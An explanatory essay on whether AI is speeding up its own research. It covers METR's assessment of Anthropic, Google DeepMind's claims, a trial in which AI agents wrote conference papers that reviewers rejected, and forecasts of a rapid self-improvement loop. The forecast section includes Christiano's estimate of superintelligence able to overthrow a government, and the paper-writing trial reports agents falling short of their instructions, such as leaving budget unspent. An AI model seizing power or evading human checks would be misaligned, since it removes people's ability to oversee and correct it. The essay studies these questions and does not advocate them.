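Neither figure applies directly to AI. A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research, and A has to measure how much research the AI can do. AI has done a substantial share of AI research for only about a year, so there is hardly any data for measuring this. Anyone confident that r is above or below 1 is relying mostly on an analogy.

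### Scarce chips and slow experiments

The formula also assumes that researchers need nothing but ability. In practice they have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and a brilliant researcher without chips can't find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

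software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI supplies all the labour but the amount of computing power stays fixed, new research is proportional to A^0.55 instead of A. Growth then speeds up only if 0.55 × r is above 1, or r is above about 1.8. With r = 1.2, growth would have sped up if research were proportional to A, but now it slows down, and each doubling takes about 22 percent longer than the last.

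In practice, companies keep adding computing power. If it doubled every year and r were 1.2, AI's ability would settle into doubling about every seven and a half months. That would be extremely fast, but it would be steady growth rather than an explosion, and would last only as long as somebody kept building chips and power stations.

Greenblatt's model may overstate how much AI would speed up research, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Jones and Tonetti's formula allows much less substitution. If labour accounts for 55 percent of research and is as hard to substitute for computing power as they assume for tasks in general, unlimited labour would speed up research by only about 40 percent.

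Experiments also take time. Training a large model can take months, and results from small, quick experiments don't always hold in large models. As in the ten-step battery project, making every other step instantaneous doesn't shorten this one. But better researchers waste fewer experiments, so skill can partly make up for a shortage of chips or time. Until 2026 there was little evidence of how much it can.

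### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which was given inside access to Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also saw data on unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

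METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

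The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone who excluded unreleased models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

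Readers also have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and calls METR an organisation with close ties to the industry. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

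The result is worth taking seriously partly because it surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been describing something similar for months.

Even if the figure of two is exactly right, it doesn't show that Anthropic's AI has entered a loop. AI may have given researchers a one-time gain, as would happen if machines took over 90 of 100 research tasks and then no more. In a loop, the pace would keep rising as the models improved. Both would begin with a bend in the graph, so a single bend can't show which is happening. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

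### Why a doubling takes so much extra labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is much more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from it how much extra research labour AI must be supplying.

Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of the same power. Suppose each source adds one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that total while computing power grows at the same rate, researchers have to contribute three units instead of one. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in their contribution. If labour and computing power matter equally for experiments, research output rises with the square root of labour, so raising output two to three times takes four to nine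 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that it would take about ten times as much labour.

This is equivalent to giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days of working time for each day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Kwa (2026), writing at METR in July, used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption when machines can produce code so easily.

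Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation also supports the sceptics, because if ten times as much labour only doubles the rate of progress, scarce computing power is already greatly weakening the self-improvement loop.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks computing power explains even more. He means the computing power used for experiments, whereas METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power that goes into the finished models. When AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more worthwhile, so a sensible company buys more chips for research. In Greenblatt's model, quadrupling both labour and computing power makes research four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI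 accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration if the extra chips are counted separately.

One could reply that Anthropic bought those chips because of AI, so their effect is AI's effect too. That is a fair point about why progress sped up, but it matters less to whether AI can improve itself, because the supply of chips would still limit what a model could do. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting computing power for research would slow AI progress more than METR's figure suggests.

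### Google's report and its chief's remarks

Unlike Anthropic, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the company's recent models and how quickly it released them (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. AI was helping researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

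The two statements can both be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much of the work while progress stays at its old pace. Something may also have changed in the month between the statements. Or Kavukcuoglu may have used a fashionable phrase for what the October report called partial automation. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines recursive self-improvement as techniques that let AI systems "contribute to" enhancing their successors. This is a loose standard, which a machinist's lathe also meets when it makes parts for a better lathe.

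Frequent releases are weak evidence that models are improving faster, because a company can also release four models in five weeks if it has simply decided to sell more versions.

### The papers that reviewers rejected

Anthropic and Google measured what happens when people and AI do research together. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues on the CRUX project tested AI alone by giving agents whole research projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this method a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

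They found two good papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, without access to the paper itself. Its goal was to write a paper worthy of a top conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments and free use of the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

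The reviewers rejected both papers. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1, and both reviewers were confident or certain of their judgement. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing dense, and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had also proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small data sets they had invented or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They spent less than half of their budget for running the model, although they could see how much was left and had been told to use it. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and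 never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats. The final papers also broke the conference's rules on length.

The trial has obvious weaknesses, starting with its sample of only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The result also supports a well-known thesis of Narayanan and Kapoor. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They have also published the reviews, so others can judge how harsh the reviewers were. The six-day limit does not seem to have been the main problem, since agents that stopped early with money left would not obviously have done better with a month.

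The paper's age is a more serious limitation. It dates from August, and both companies have since released stronger models. If those models can pass the same trial, the rejections are already out of date. CRUX plans to repeat the trial regularly, so it should find out fairly soon whether the newer models can pass.

### Verifiable and open-ended research

Kapoor and Narayanan think the rejected papers reflect a general pattern. With Bommasani, they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with clearly checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that most tests of self-improvement use checkable tasks.

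AI is very good at those tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents outdid experts at tuning small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones. In each case a program could score the result, so the agent could try something, look at the score, keep what worked and try again.

A researcher can't use a score to decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it, or when to abandon an approach and start over, and the CRUX agents did these things badly. This also matters for interpreting METR's figure of two, which comes largely from tests with clear answers. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. It found no acceleration on another test, though there were too few early results to be sure.

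The chasm would matter less if AI research consisted mostly of checkable tasks. A company can test the kind of recipe Patel had in mind, for instance, by training a model with it. Some small loops like this already exist. In a discussion with Patel, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described how the programming tool Cursor updates its model. According to 张's Chinese article *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How Far Are We from Recursive Self-Improvement?"), Cursor tests a new version every five hours, releases it if it scores better, and otherwise discards it.

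Loops like this tend to slow down and eventually stop. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates a model begins to lose general abilities it had learned earlier. Methods that prevent this loss change the model so little that it learns little. Another participant, Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra, said that a developer who keeps training the same model will eventually stop making progress and have to train a new one from scratch. In the formula, r is well below 1 for a loop that only updates an existing model.

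O'Neill also distinguished this kind of automated research, which has a fixed and measurable goal, from open-ended science that changes the goal. DeepMind once hoped to reach general intelligence by training systems to play games. At OpenAI, Alec Radford instead trained a model to predict the next word in ordinary text, which led to GPT. Improving scores at games would not have produced that idea. If AI research needs a change of goal like this every few years, AI that can only improve scores will progress very fast between changes but need a person to make each one.

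That may still be a short wait. Human researchers still have ideas, and AI that carries out each one in a week instead of a year would let them find out much sooner which are good. The evidence from Anthropic and CRUX is consistent with this view, with agents doing the engineering, people supplying the judgement, and research going perhaps twice as fast. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and for now the best answer is a company, including its employees, chips and models.

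### How soon a rapid loop might begin

The term "self-improvement" covers so many things that Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, devoted a post in November to the terminology (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). The most important distinction for forecasts is between AI that helps researchers, AI that replaces them and AI that replaces everyone who works at a computer. AI clearly helps researchers already. *AI 2027* calls an AI that could take over AI research a superhuman AI researcher, and predicts that it would quickly lead to one that could do all white-collar work.

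Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's assessment and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He notes that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate makes a large difference to the predicted date.

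Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He made the forecast in an interview that Patel (2026) introduces in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks a system could become that capable even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not slow AI's self-improvement, because the AI would not need to learn from them. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

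Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu, expects a longer wait. In November he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, on Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

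The two forecasts can differ widely even if they rest on similar views of how AI works. In the example above, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 lengthened the time AI takes to become a thousand times as able from about three years to about twelve. Nobody can measure r that precisely, so two well-informed people can easily end up a decade apart. Full automation is also a more demanding standard than superhuman research, because it includes physical work, which requires building robots.

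Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two men agreed. Both thought that a 20 percent chance was enough to require a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty with it. Erdil's position is therefore a poor argument for doing nothing.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion. He has a point, since neither Buterin's dictator with an army of obedient robots nor an attacker who uses AI to break into a virology laboratory needs an intelligence explosion. But how fast AI improves still matters, because it affects how long people have to prepare for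 either threat.

### Whether acceleration is anything new

Someone who sees AI as part of the ordinary history of technology can accept most of the evidence from 2026 and still deny that the loop is new, because progress has long led to more progress. Better farming supported more people, who had more ideas, including ideas about farming. In Crawford's simplest model of the long record, each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before. An AI loop with r = 1.2 would accelerate much more gently, with each doubling only 11 percent shorter than the last, but its first doublings would take months rather than centuries.

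This is a good answer to anyone who thinks acceleration by itself makes AI different in kind, but a weaker reason to expect the loop to stay manageable. The old loop depended on people, who had to grow up before they could invent anything, so each cycle took at least a generation or so. It also slowed without anyone planning it, because richer families had fewer children.

A self-improvement loop that included chips would have neither limit, but it would have others, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, the supply of electricity and investors' willingness to wait. Governments could add another by restricting computing power for research. While people still choose the research questions, companies can also slow the loop by having those people stop and check what the models are doing, but a company that did this alone would fall behind the others.
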